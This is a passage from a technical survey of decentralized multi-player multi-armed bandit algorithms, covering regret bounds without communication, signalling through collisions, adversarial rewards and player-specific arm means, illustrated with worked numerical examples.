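The clock face works only for three arms. *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) replaces it with a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, which each player makes alone, using its own averages. A player starts with all arms undecided and repeats the following steps until it knows its top M arms.

1. It sorts the undecided arms by average and computes the spread, which is the highest average minus the lowest.
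2. It goes down the list and cuts at the first difference between neighbours that is at least c times the spread. The number c is random, lies between 0 and 1/K, and is the same for all players.
3. It keeps as undecided only the group that contains the M-th place.

Some difference is always large enough, because at most K − 1 differences add up to the spread. In the running example, the spread is 0.7 and the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If c = 0.18, the threshold is 0.126, so the player cuts between arms 3 and 4 and finds the top three in one step. If c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.07, so the player separates arm 1 from the others, then continues with arms 2 to 5 and a new random number.

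A comparison can be too close to call. If c is about 0.143, the threshold almost equals the first difference of 0.1, so one player might cut after arm 1 while another cuts after arm 3. A player that finds a comparison too close stops and treats the remaining arms as undecided. The further down a player is, the wider the margins it uses for earlier comparisons, so two players with similar estimates are never more than one step apart.

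Each step also has an assignment of arms to players, corresponding to the colours in what Bubeck and colleagues call a coloured partition. Arms from an undecided group fill the places still open in the top M. From one step to the next, every player whose arm remains in use keeps it, and the others move to arms that nobody held before. Two players who are one step apart therefore hold different arms. Shared random numbers determine which undecided arms are in use in each round, so that each player keeps sampling every undecided arm.

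If the players stop at the very first step in the running example, they occupy three random arms out of five and lose 0.6 per round on average. This is rare, for the same reason as on the clock face. The loss is at most M times the spread, and the chance that the random threshold falls too close to a difference shrinks in proportion as the spread grows. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

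$$M\,K^{11/2}\sqrt{T\log T},$$

and that with probability at least 1 − 1/T the players never collide.

### What the factor means for 5 and 20 arms

The decisions contribute a factor of $K^4$. A player may take up to $K$ steps with up to $K$ comparisons each, which gives $K^2$, and the bound on the chance of a close call contributes another $K^2$. The remaining $K^{3/2}$ comes from exploration, since a player may sample an undecided arm only about once in $K$ rounds and needs wider margins.

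For K = 5, $K^{11/2}$ is about 7,000. With three players and T = 100,000, the bound is 22 million units, without counting its constant factor, while the players can earn at most 240,000. The bound falls below the most they can earn after about 1.6 billion rounds. For K = 20, $K^{11/2}$ is about 14 million, and this takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ rounds. If radios chose a channel every millisecond, it would take 19 days with 5 channels and about 375,000 years with 20.

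The algorithm's constants are also enormous. The players begin by cycling through all arms for $10^9 K\log(KT)$ rounds. With five arms, they would spend any game shorter than about 136 billion rounds entirely on this cycling, and three players on the running example would lose an average of 0.6 per round. Smaller constants might work well, but the proof does not cover them.

Boursier and Perchet identify the dependence on K as this result's weakness. Bubeck and colleagues give no lower bound that grows like $K^{11/2}$, so the factor may reflect their proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The theorem shows that any number of players can avoid both collisions and regret proportional to T, but it is of little help for designing a network with 20 channels.

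### The price of never communicating

The √T guarantee is also weak when the gap is large. Players who send messages have regret of order log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap, so their regret shrinks as the gap grows. Liu and Sellke (2022) prove in *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* that players who never communicate cannot achieve this rate for all gaps at once.

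They show that every such rule corresponds to a list of gap sizes $1=\Delta_0>\Delta_1>\dots>\Delta_J=1/\sqrt T$. If Δ lies between $\Delta_{j+1}$ and $\Delta_j$, the rule's worst-case regret on problems with gap at least Δ is at least of order $1/(\Delta_j\Delta_{j+1}\log T)$. For any such list, Liu and Sellke also give a rule that achieves regret $1/(\Delta_j\Delta_{j+1})$ up to a factor of $MK^6\log^2(KT)$. The next table compares some choices of list at T = 100,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of M and K.

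| Rule | Gap 0.3 | Gap 0.03 | Gap 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with messages | 3 | 33 | 316 |
| no communication, list 1, 1/√T | 316 | 316 | 316 |
| no communication, each entry half the last | 11 | 1,100 | 100,000 |
| no communication, list 1, 0.1, 1/√T | 10 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The second row is the guarantee of Bubeck and colleagues, and the third has the same 1/Δ² growth as Alternate Exploration. A rule tuned for gaps above 0.1 does well there but has ten times the √T regret rate for smaller gaps. Liu and Sellke therefore advise against tuning for large gaps unless one is very confident that the gap is large. This is consistent with the result that Alternate Exploration's regret is only M times the centralised bound, because that result describes a fixed gap as T grows without limit.

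The lower bound holds even if every player sees a fresh reward from every arm in every round, so the extra regret comes from coordination rather than exploration. The proof applies the clock-face argument to circles at several distances from the centre. Somewhere on each circle, two players with nearly equal estimates must either risk a collision or play a worse arm.

Liu and Sellke's rule avoids collisions throughout the game with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Its guarantee therefore hardly depends on what players observe when they collide, and would hold even if an adversary falsified the feedback after every collision.

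## When players cannot tell a collision from a zero reward

Players need to recognise collisions if they want to claim separate arms or send messages by colliding, but not if they avoid collisions altogether. Without collision sensing, they can only infer collisions from their rewards, and a run of zeros can mean either that the arm is poor or that another player has settled on it.

A long run of zeros is still strong evidence of a collision if the player knows roughly the arm's mean reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, an arm with mean μ gives a lone player n zeros in a row with probability $(1-\mu)^n \le e^{-\mu n}$, which is at most 1/T once n reaches (log T)/μ. For T = 100,000, a player can infer a collision from 5 zeros in a row on arm 1, but needs 52 on arm 5 and about 11,500 on an arm with mean 0.001. With collision sensing, one round is enough on any arm. The player also does not know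 the means at the start, so it does not know how long to wait.

### Learning while colliding

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gave the first guarantees for players without collision sensing. Its simplest algorithm assumes that the players know M and T.

1. Each player draws arms at random and divides each arm's average reward by $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$, the probability that nobody else chose the arm. In the running example this is 0.64. Arm 1 pays 0.576 per visit on average, and 0.576/0.64 gives the true mean of 0.9.
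2. The player stops estimating in the first round τ in which its M-th and (M+1)-th best estimates differ by at least $3\sqrt{g/\tau}$, where g = 128K log(3KM²T²).
3. It keeps drawing at random for another 24τ rounds.
4. It plays Musical Chairs on its own top M arms and settles on the first one that gives it a positive reward.

The wait in step 3 protects the other players' estimates. Dividing by 0.64 is correct only while everyone draws at random. If player 1 settled on arm 1 early, player 2 would receive only zeros from it and rate the best arm as the worst. With high probability, every player's τ lies between g/Δ² and 25g/Δ², where Δ is the gap. A player who waits until round 25τ can therefore assume that the others have finished estimating.

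The regret is of order MK log T/Δ², but the constants are large. In the running example with T = 100,000, g is about 17,900 and step 1 lasts at least 199,000 rounds, so the players would draw at random for the whole game.

If the gap is 0, the players never leave step 1. Lugosi and Mehrabian's second algorithm still works in that case, but the players must know a lower bound μ on the mean of the M-th best arm. They explore by playing Musical Chairs many times, for 4K log(6KM²T)/μ rounds each time. A player who finds no seat in that time can conclude that others hold every arm it wanted whose mean is at least μ. If a player never gets to explore some arm, that arm either has a mean below μ or is permanently occupied, and the player decides which from its own earlier average there.

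Exploration takes much longer when the known lower bound μ is loose. In the running example, one pass of exploration includes 15 games of Musical Chairs. These take 7,300 rounds with μ = 0.7, the exact mean of arm 3, and 51,000 rounds, half of the horizon, with μ = 0.1. The regret is of order K²M log²T/μ + KM√(T log T) for any gap.

Lugosi and Mehrabian do not need the known bound if players may leave the game. A player who cannot secure an arm then stops playing, and loses little reward because only arms with low mean rewards are still free.

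### Sending digits over an unreliable arm

Players can still communicate through forced collisions if the sender repeats each bit. The receiver stays on its arm for n rounds, and the sender joins it in every round to send a 1 or in none to send a 0. The receiver decodes a 0 if it gets any positive reward and a 1 otherwise. A 1 therefore always arrives correctly, but the receiver misreads a 0 if the arm's reward is zero in all n rounds. A channel with this one-sided error is called a Z-channel.

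To keep the chance of misreading a digit below 1/T, the players need about (log T)/μ_min rounds per digit, where μ_min is a lower bound, known to them in advance, on all the means. In the running example the lowest mean is 0.2, so each digit takes 58 rounds at T = 100,000. SIC-MMAB sends 858 digits, which would take about 49,000 rounds and raise the loss from messages from about 680 units to about 39,000.

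In 2020, Chengshuai Shi and colleagues shortened the messages with an algorithm called EC-SIC. The sender encodes the whole message with an error-correcting code, so the receiver can correct a few misread digits without the sender repeating each digit many times. The players have to know the gap as well as μ_min, because the gap determines how many digits each message needs.

The regret of both EC-SIC and SIC-MMAB2, a no-sensing version of SIC-MMAB by Boursier and Perchet, grows like 1/μ_(K), where μ_(K) is the lowest mean. The players should rarely use that arm, but its mean determines how long they need to get ranks and exchange messages. With many arms, at least one is likely to be very poor. If the means of 20 arms are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest is 0.048 on average, and sending a digit then takes about 240 rounds.

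### Agreeing on one good arm

The players can avoid this loss if they all signal on the same good arm. Sending a digit on an arm with mean μ takes (log T)/μ rounds, and each round adds at most M times the best mean to the regret. If μ is close to the best mean, each digit adds at most about M log T, even if every arm has a low mean. Wei Huang, Richard Combes and Cindy Trinh use this idea in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information*.

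The players must agree on the good arm before they can send messages, which is difficult. They do so in phases p = 1, 2, 3, ..., and the standard halves with each phase.

1. Every player draws arms at random and accepts each arm whose average reward is at least $2^{1-p}$.
2. The players then go through the arms one by one. When arm ℓ comes up, any player who rejected it sits on it for the whole period. The players who accepted it draw arms at random.
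3. A player who receives a positive reward on arm ℓ during that period confirms it and stops.

Any player who rejected the arm can veto it, because anyone else who tries it collides with that player and receives 0. If everyone accepted the arm, each player almost certainly receives a positive reward from it at some point, so they all stop together with the same arm. With high probability, that arm's mean is at least one eighth of the best mean.

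On the running example, no player accepts an arm in phase 1, because the arm would need an average reward of 1. All three players then play each arm in turn, colliding every time, and receive nothing. In phase 2 the threshold is 0.5, and arm 1 passes because its average reward is 0.576 while everyone chooses arms at random. At T = 100,000, reaching agreement takes about 3,700 rounds and loses about 5,400 units of reward.

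The players then get ranks by playing Musical Chairs using only the good arm. They divide time into blocks of K rounds, and each player picks a round in the block instead of an arm. A player who gets a positive reward in its chosen round keeps that round. The players then count themselves and explore in turns, as in SIC-MMAB. They send their results to a leader, who decides which arms to accept and reject. The players use the good arm to send every digit.

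In the example, the players know only that the good arm's mean is at least 0.25, so sending a digit takes 56 rounds, hardly fewer than the 58 before. The advantage is much larger when one arm is very poor. If arm 5 had a mean of 0.001, sending a digit would still take 56 rounds, compared with 11,500 if the players had to allow for the poorest arm.

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC on 5, 10 and 20 arms, with means evenly spaced from 1 to 0.01 and half as many players as arms. Their algorithm had much lower regret, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but did slightly worse in some very short games. When they lowered the smallest mean to 0.001, with five arms and 100,000 rounds, the other two algorithms never began exploring.

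The messages still add regret of order KM² log²(1/Δ) log T, because each digit takes about log T rounds to send. Boursier and Perchet point out that this can be much larger than the regret from exploration. In the running example, ignoring constants, exploration contributes 61 units of regret, the set-up 860 and the messages 750. Huang and colleagues do not know whether players without collision sensing can match the centralised lower bound.

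### Collisions that still pay something

Huang and colleagues' method treats a positive reward as proof that no collision occurred. This fails if a transmission sometimes succeeds despite a collision. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan, 2021) allows colliding players to receive rewards with an unknown mean, as long as it is no higher than the worst arm's mean.

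The players have ranks from the start and take turns on all the arms. Each player waits until its estimates fall into two clearly separate groups. Player 1 then sends the split to the others as K digits, one per arm, with a 1 for every arm in the upper group. In the running example, the largest gap between neighbouring arms is between arms 3 and 4, so a single message, 11100, settles the top three. If the upper group has fewer than M arms, that many players each keep one of them for good, and the others continue with the remaining arms. If it has more than M, all players continue within it.

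To send a 1, player 1 keeps pulling the arm it considers best for a fixed period. The others notice that an arm they had found to be good now gives much lower rewards. They must know when to listen for this drop, even though each player detects the split at a slightly different time.

Pacchiano and colleagues show that all these times, on a suitable scale, fall within an interval whose ends differ by a factor of nine. Such an interval contains exactly one power of nine, so the players can use powers of nine as scheduled times. Player 1 skips one scheduled time to be sure that everyone is listening.

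The players send at most K − 1 such messages, so they communicate far less than under Huang and colleagues' algorithm. But they must explore much longer before the first message. In the running example, with a 1/T chance of failure, each player needs at least 53,000 samples of every arm, or 265,000 rounds. The gap-dependent term in the regret bound is also larger, by a factor of order MK².

The next table compares the bounds up to constant factors. As before, $d_k$ is the M-th best mean minus the k-th best, and all the players know K and T. In the EC-SIC row, E measures how fast the chance of misreading a coded message falls as the message gets longer.

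| Algorithm | Must also know in advance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and Mehrabian, for a positive gap | M | KM log T/Δ² |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian, for any gap | M, lower bound μ on the M-th best mean | K²M log²T/μ + KM√(T log T) |
| SIC-MMAB2 (Boursier and Perchet) | lower bound on the lowest mean | M Σ log T/$d_k$ + K²M log T/μ_(K) |
| EC-SIC (Shi and colleagues) | lower bound on the lowest mean, gap | Σ log T/$d_k$ + KM log T/μ_(K) + KM² log(1/Δ) log T/E |
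| Huang and colleagues | nothing | Σ log T/$d_k$ + K²M log T + KM² log²(1/Δ) log T |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | M, ranks | M(K − M)K² log T/Δ, up to logarithms of M and K, plus terms without Δ |

### Rewards that an opponent has fixed

Every method so far assumes that an arm with a positive mean will soon give a nonzero reward. In a harder model, an opponent fixes the reward of every arm in every round before the game starts. Regret is then the gap between the players' total reward and that of the best fixed set of M arms in hindsight. The opponent can set arm 1's reward to 0 for 1,000 rounds and to 1 afterwards, so even a long run of zeros does not prove a collision.

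The opponent must choose the rewards in advance, because players cannot do well against one who reacts to their moves. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves this for two players on three arms who have no shared randomness, even if they can detect collisions. Before each round, the opponent calculates the probability that each player will choose each arm, based on that player's past observations.

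- If some player chooses one arm with probability at least 3/4, the opponent sets that arm to 0 and the others to 1. The players lose at least 3/4 on average.
- Otherwise each player has two arms that it chooses with probability at least 1/8. The players share one of these, since there are only three arms, and they collide on it with probability at least 1/64. The opponent sets all arms to 1, and the players lose at least 2/64 = 1/32.

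The best fixed pair leaves out the arm the opponent blocked most often, so it loses at most 2/3 per blocked round on average. The players do worse than that by at least 1/12 in each blocked round and 1/32 in every other round, so their regret is at least T/32.

Players with collision sensing can do much better against an opponent who commits in advance. Meghana Bande and Venugopal Veeravalli achieved regret of order $T^{3/4}$ in 2019, and Pragnya Alatur and colleagues improved this to $T^{2/3}$ by using a leader. Bubeck and colleagues reached order $\sqrt{T}$ for two players, up to logarithmic factors.

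Without sensing, one approach is to limit the rewards the opponent can set. Chengshuai Shi and Cong Shen assumed in 2021 that no arm gives a reward of 0 for more than W rounds in a row. A player who knows W can send a digit reliably in W + 1 rounds. If W grows like $T^\alpha$, the regret grows like $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$. This gives no guarantee if an arm can stay at 0 for most of the game.

### A safe arm for the fast player

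Bubeck and colleagues found a strategy for two players without sensing that sets no such limit. The players exchange no messages. One player is slow, changing arms only at fixed times that both know, and never chooses arm 1. The other is fast and can therefore always use arm 1 without risking a collision.

1. At the start of each block of rounds, the fast player's list contains only arm 1.
2. It plays a standard single-player rule called Exp3 on its list. Exp3 chooses arms at random and favours those with a high estimated total reward, so it does not rely on fixed means.
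3. Now and then it tries an arm outside the list. If the arm pays anything, the slow player cannot be there, and the fast player adds the arm to its list until the block ends.

If the fast player gets a reward of 0 every time it tries an arm, either the slow player is on that arm or the arm has a low mean reward. The fast player loses little by ignoring the arm in either case, so it does not need to know which is true.

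The block length balances two losses. With R blocks, the slow player makes only R decisions, each affecting T/R rounds, so it loses about T/√R. The fast player restarts learning in every block and loses about √(TR) in total. These losses are equal when R = √T, which gives regret of order $KT^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. For T = 100,000, this means about 316 blocks of 316 rounds.

The slow player needs a stronger guarantee than low regret. Suppose that only arm 1 gives rewards in the first third of the game, only arm 2 in the second third, and both in the last third. A slow player who chooses arm 1 in the first third, arm 2 in the second and arm 3 in the last earns 2T/3, as much as the best fixed arm, so it has no regret. But its partner can earn at most T/3, so together they earn at most T, while arms 1 and 2 would have given them 4T/3. Bubeck and colleagues therefore have the slow player use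 a rule with low swap regret, which means that the player could not have earned much more by switching from one arm to another in every round where it chose the first. In this example, the player could have earned T/3 more by choosing arm 2 instead of arm 3.

With $M$ players, each has its own block length, and the regret grows like $T^{1-1/(2M)}$. The exponent is 5/6 for three players and 0.95 for ten.

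Bubeck and colleagues thought that players without sensing could not send messages reliably. They conjectured that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ was unavoidable even for two players, and thought the exponent might get worse with more. A related problem supported this view. When a single player loses a fixed amount for every change of arm, the best possible regret against an opponent grows like $T^{2/3}$, because the player has to switch often to learn. With several players, every change in their assignment to arms seemed to require a message.

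### Messages that an opponent can only delay

Gan refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a strategy whose regret is of order $M^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}$, up to a factor of log²(KMT), for any number of players below K. One player is the coordinator and the other M − 1 are followers. The strategy uses half of the rounds for learning, a quarter for messages from the coordinator and a quarter for messages to it. The Lean formalisation covers the mathematical results but not the claims about computing time.

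In the repeated-digit method, a receiver can prove a 0 but can only infer a 1 from the absence of positive rewards, which an opponent can also cause. Gan's method lets the receiver prove both. In each message round, a schedule known to all players specifies a random selection of the message's digits and an extra 0 or 1. The sender adds up the selected digits and the extra digit, and joins the receiver's arm only if the sum is even. A positive reward therefore proves that the sum was odd.

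The next table shows a player sending 101.

| Round | Selected digits | Extra | Sum | Sender | Receiver's reward | Receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, second | 0 | 1 | stays away | positive | first and second differ |
| 2 | second, third | 1 | 2 | joins | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | third | 0 | 1 | stays away | 0 (the arm pays nothing) | nothing |
| 4 | first, third | 1 | 3 | stays away | positive | first and third are equal |
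| 5 | third | 0 | 1 | stays away | positive | third is 1 |

The receiver now knows that the third digit is 1, so the first is 1 and the second is 0. The opponent delayed the message by setting the arm to 0 in round 3, but could not falsify it. The extra digit makes the sum odd with probability 1/2 whatever the message is, so the opponent cannot prepare for particular messages. The receiver collects somewhat more equations than there are digits, which makes a wrong solution very unlikely. For three players, five arms and T = 100,000, Gan's formulas give 195 digits and 258 equations per message.

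### Why blocking the messages does not pay

An opponent can still delay a message for any number of rounds. Gan measures the delay by the reward available while the players wait, rather than by the number of rounds.

Let g be the number of arms that pay anything in a given round. A waiting message gains one equation if four things happen together. The round must be for messages in the right direction, which has probability 1/4, and the schedule must select the right follower, with probability 1/(M − 1). The sum must be odd, with probability 1/2, and the receiver's randomly chosen arm must pay something, with probability g/K. The chance of progress is therefore

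$$\frac14\cdot\frac1{M-1}\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac gK=\frac{g}{8(M-1)K}.$$

The best M arms can yield at most the smaller of g and M in that round, so the players cannot lose more than that. With three players and five arms, the chance is g/80.

| Arms that pay | Chance of progress per round | Average wait for one equation | Most the players can lose per round | Most they lose per equation, on average |
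|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25% | 16 rounds | 3 | 48 |
| 3 | 3.75% | 27 rounds | 3 | 80 |
| 1 | 1.25% | 80 rounds | 1 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | no progress | 0 | 0 |

Sending a complete message adds at most 8(M − 1)K = 80 units to the regret on average, however the opponent spaces the zeros and even if the message takes most of the game to arrive. When the opponent sets every arm to 0, the message makes no progress, but the players lose nothing. Messages to several followers can wait at the same time, which adds only a little to the total.

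### One fast player and M − 1 slow ones

The players must also send few messages. Gan keeps a weight for every arm, which grows exponentially with the arm's estimated total reward, and draws M arms at random, favoring sets with large weights. The followers take M − 1 of these arms and rarely move. The coordinator draws a new arm for the remaining place in every round. It does not need to tell anyone, since it avoids the followers' arms. Its constant moves provide the exploration that learning requires. This is why the comparison with a player penalized for every change of arm fails.

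The followers can keep the same arm most of the time and still follow the updated probabilities. Suppose a follower's arm is arm 1 or arm 2 with probability 0.5 each, and after an update the probabilities should be 0.52 and 0.48. The coordinator keeps the old arm with probability 0.9. Otherwise it draws again, choosing arm 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 1 then has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, as required, and the follower keeps its arm more than 90% of the time. The trick dates from 2010, and Bubeck and colleagues had used it for two players with collision sensing.

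The trick requires that the recorded rewards carry no information about the followers' current arms. Gan therefore records at most one reward per round and chooses the recording probabilities to be independent of those arms.

The expected number of changes is of order √(MT/K), and each change loses about MK units, ignoring logarithms. Their product is $M^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}$, or about 3,700 in the running example. A controller's regret against the same opponent is of order √(MKT), or about 1,200. Gan leaves open whether the extra factor of M is necessary.

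Since the players have no shared randomness for choosing a schedule, they use a public table of possible schedules, one per row, which the opponent may also know. After the opponent has fixed the rewards, the coordinator secretly picks a row and sends its number to the followers through collisions. For three players, five arms and T = 100,000, the table has about 1.2 billion rows, so a row number takes 31 bits.

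The coordinator cannot see whether the followers have learned the row, so it counts its own positive rewards. It starts the main part of the strategy once enough reward has been available for every follower to have learned the row with high probability.

### What the bound covers and what it assumes

Gan's bound holds for every table of rewards fixed before the game, including one filled with independent random draws with fixed means. On average, the best set of M arms in hindsight earns at least as much as the M arms with the highest means, so regret against the top-M arms is no larger than regret against the best set in hindsight. The result requires no positive gap and no lower bound on any mean, unlike the earlier square-root and logarithmic results without collision sensing or shared randomness.

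However, for random rewards with a clear gap, Huang and colleagues' bound is much better for large T because it grows like log T. Gan asks whether one algorithm could achieve logarithmic regret in that case and √T regret against an opponent, without knowing which it faces.

The strategy needs distinct labels, a shared clock, known K, M and T, the public table, and an opponent who does not react. Its messages are also slow. In the running example, an average of three arms give a reward each round, so a message of 258 equations would take about 6,900 rounds. In 100,000 rounds, the players could send about 14 such messages one after another, far fewer than √(MT/K), which is about 245. In short games, Gan's strategy avoids this by keeping the players on M fixed arms without learning anything. In longer games, the number of computing steps grows like T³, up to logarithmic factors.

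## When an arm is worth different amounts to different players

The algorithms so far assume that each arm has the same mean for all players. In the running example, the three players together earn 2.4 per round no matter how they divide arms 1, 2 and 3 among themselves. If the means differ between players, it also matters who gets which arm. The following means come from a simulation in *Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018).

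| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Player 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Player 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A matching assigns each player a different arm, and the players want the matching with the highest total reward. In this example, the best matching puts player 1 on arm 3, player 2 on arm 2 and player 3 on arm 1, for a total of 1.55 per round. Arm 3 is the best arm for every player, but player 3 has a decent alternative and player 1 does not. The second-best matching earns 1.2. In the heterogeneous setting, the gap Δ is the difference between these two totals, which is 0.35 here.

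A controller who knows the means can find the best matching quickly with the Hungarian algorithm. Trying every matching would be impractical in larger networks, because 10 players can be matched to 20 arms in about 670 billion ways.

### Assignments that no pair wants to swap

Players can try to improve a matching by trading arms. Boursier and Perchet describe two algorithms that do this, one by Avner and Mannor and one by Darak and Hanawal. The players first settle on different arms. Occasionally, a player proposes a swap to whoever holds the arm it likes best. If that player refuses, the proposer tries its second choice, and so on. Once the players know their own mean rewards well enough, they reach a matching in which no two players both want to trade.

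Such a matching can be poor. Suppose in the example that player 1 holds arm 1, player 2 holds arm 2 and player 3 holds arm 3. Player 1 would gain 0.8 by trading with player 3, but player 3 would lose 0.4 and refuses. No other pair wants to trade, so the players' total stays at 1.15 per round, 0.4 below the best possible.

The loss can be almost the whole reward. Let two players have these means:

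| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 0.05 |

If player 1 holds arm 1 and player 2 holds arm 2, each earns 0.05. Trading arms would raise their total from 0.1 to 1, but player 1 would earn all of it and player 2 would earn 0, so player 2 refuses. If each player earned ε instead of 0.05 before the trade, the best matching would earn 1/(2ε) times as much as the one they are stuck in. This ratio, which also appears in an example by Boursier and Perchet, grows without limit as ε shrinks.

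### Why the order of preferences is not enough

Players cannot always find the best matching if they know only the order in which each player prefers the arms. Suppose two players both prefer arm 1 to arm 2. In one case, player 1's means are 0.9 and 0.1 and player 2's are 0.9 and 0.8. Player 1 should then get arm 1, which gives a total of 1.7 rather than 1.0. In the other case, the two players' means are swapped, so player 2 should get arm 1. A rule that uses only the orders of preference must treat both cases alike because the orders are the same. If it always gives arm 1 to player 1, it loses 0.7 per round in the second case. If it assigns arm 1 by tossing a fair coin, it loses 0.35 per round on average in both cases.

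The players therefore have to learn how much an arm is worth to the others. Kalathil and colleagues solved this by letting players send each other real numbers, which they use to bid for arms in an auction. A player who would lose 0.8 by giving up arm 1 outbids one who would lose 0.1. But the standard model doesn't let players send messages directly. Two later approaches need only collisions. In one, the players search at random under rules that favour high total reward. In the other, they send their estimates in binary by colliding on purpose.

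### Game of Thrones

Bistritz and Leshem use the random search. Their algorithm is called Game of Thrones, in contrast to Musical Chairs, where a player can settle on any free arm among the best ones. In the heterogeneous setting, each player has one "throne", its arm in the best matching.

The algorithm runs in epochs, and epoch k has three phases.

1. Exploration, for a number of rounds proportional to $k^\delta$, where δ is a small positive constant. Players draw arms at random and estimate their own means from the rounds without a collision.
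2. The Game of Thrones phase, also proportional to $k^\delta$. Players search for the best matching according to their estimates.
3. Exploitation, for a number of rounds proportional to $2^k$. Each player stays on the arm on which it was most often settled in roughly the last half of the Game of Thrones phases.

In the second phase, each player is either content or discontent. A content player has a home arm. It tries another arm at random with a small probability $\varepsilon^c$ and otherwise chooses its home arm. A discontent player chooses at random from all arms in every round. All players use the same parameters ε (between 0 and 1) and c.

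A content player who chooses its home arm and does not collide stays content. In every other case, the player reconsiders. If it collided, it becomes discontent. If it did not, it makes the chosen arm its home and becomes content with probability

$$\frac{v}{v^{\max}}\;\varepsilon^{\,v^{\max}-v},$$

where v is its estimated mean for that arm and $v^{\max}$ is its highest estimated mean. Otherwise it becomes or stays discontent. A player thus always accepts its favourite arm if it has that arm to itself, and rarely accepts a much worse one.

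Suppose all three players in the example are discontent, their estimates are correct, and ε = 0.01. If they draw the best matching, player 1 accepts arm 3 with probability 1, player 2 accepts arm 2 with probability 0.66, and player 3 accepts arm 1 with probability 0.08. The probability that all three accept is 0.052. For the second-best matching, it is 0.0021, which is 25 times smaller.

When the players' acceptance probabilities are multiplied, their exponents add up, so the product contains the factor $\varepsilon^{V-U}$, where V is the sum of the players' highest means (2.0 here) and U is the total of the matching. The players therefore settle more easily in a matching with a high total, although no player knows that total.

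Settled players leave a matching only when one of them tries another arm, which happens with probability about $3\varepsilon^c$ per round in every matching. They therefore stay about equally long in each matching but enter the best one far more often, so by this rough count they spend more than nine-tenths of their settled time in it.

Bistritz and Leshem prove that the players spend more than half of all rounds in the best matching if ε is small enough and c is larger than V − U for that matching (0.45 in the example). With a smaller c, the players could leave the best matching faster than they return to it. When the share exceeds one half, the arm on which a player was most often content is its arm in the best matching, so each player can identify its arm from its own record without any announcement.

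The exploitation phases double in length, so T rounds contain only about log₂ T epochs. The first two phases of epoch k add regret proportional to $k^\delta$, and the chance of exploiting the wrong matching eventually shrinks faster than the exploitation phases grow. The total regret is therefore of order $\log^{1+\delta} T$ for any δ > 0. A preliminary version of the paper had a bound of nearly log² T.

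The proof requires a single best matching, because if there were two, the players might drift between them and record a mixture. Bistritz and Leshem assume continuous rewards, which make exact ties between estimated totals impossible and also reveal collisions. The rules also rely on an arm having only two possible values for a player, its estimated mean or 0. According to *Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions* (2019), the rules need changes if colliding players still earn something, since players then do not know their payoffs exactly.

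### How much the tuning matters

A smaller ε makes the best matching more dominant but harder to reach. With ε = 0.0001, the best matching is 126 times as easy to enter as the second best, but the three players accept it with a probability of only 0.66%, so they need about eight times as many attempts as with ε = 0.01.

The values of ε for which the proof works depend on the means, which the players do not know. In *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players*, Boursier, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) criticise this and point out that the regret bound holds only when T exceeds a threshold that depends on the gap.

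Simulations by Bistritz and Leshem suggest that a suitable ε is easy to find in practice. On the three-player example, averaged over 100 runs, regret stayed between 400 log₂ T and 700 log₂ T and hardly changed when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude. At T = 100,000, that is a regret of 6,600 to 11,600, compared with an ideal total reward of 155,000. Their theoretical bound, with the phase lengths they used, is about 296,000, which exceeds the ideal total and so doesn't help predict regret at that horizon. In a second test with five players, five arms and 100 random sets of means, the players quickly earned more than 90% of the best total.

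These tests are small, and the search may scale badly. The three-player example has 216 combinations of home arms and states. Ten players on ten arms have about 10¹³, and the players must search long enough for the best combination to dominate. Boursier and Perchet criticize the algorithm for depending strongly on quantities other than T and for needing well-tuned values of ε and c.

### Eliminating matchings

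Players can send their estimates to a leader, which computes the best matching. If they know the gap Δ, they need to do this only once. They estimate every mean to within Δ/(2M), so the estimated total of any matching is off by at most Δ/2 and the best matching still has the highest estimated total. In the example with T = 100,000, each player needs about 2,100 samples of each arm. Collecting them by taking turns takes about 6,300 rounds and loses about 3,300 units.

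Boursier and colleagues' M-ETC-Elim algorithm removes the need to know Δ. It resembles SIC-MMAB, in which players pool their results and reject poor arms, but it cannot reject an arm for all players at once, because arm 1, for example, is nearly worthless to player 1 but the right arm for player 3. The leader therefore rejects player-arm pairs, of which there are only MK.

1. For each remaining pair, the leader computes the best matching that contains it, according to the current estimates.
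2. If the total of this matching is too far below the highest total, the leader rejects the pair.
3. The leader tells the followers which arms to play, and the players try each remaining matching for $2^p$ rounds in epoch p.
4. The followers send their new estimates to the leader by forced collisions. While waiting, players stay on their arms in the best matching found so far, so waiting loses little reward.

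When only one matching is left, the players stay with it until round T. The next table shows the process on the example.

| Pairs | Best matching that contains them (arms of players 1, 2, 3) | Total | Below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 with arm 3, player 2 with arm 2, player 3 with arm 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.55 | 0 |
| player 2 with arm 1, player 3 with arm 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| player 1 with arm 1, player 3 with arm 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
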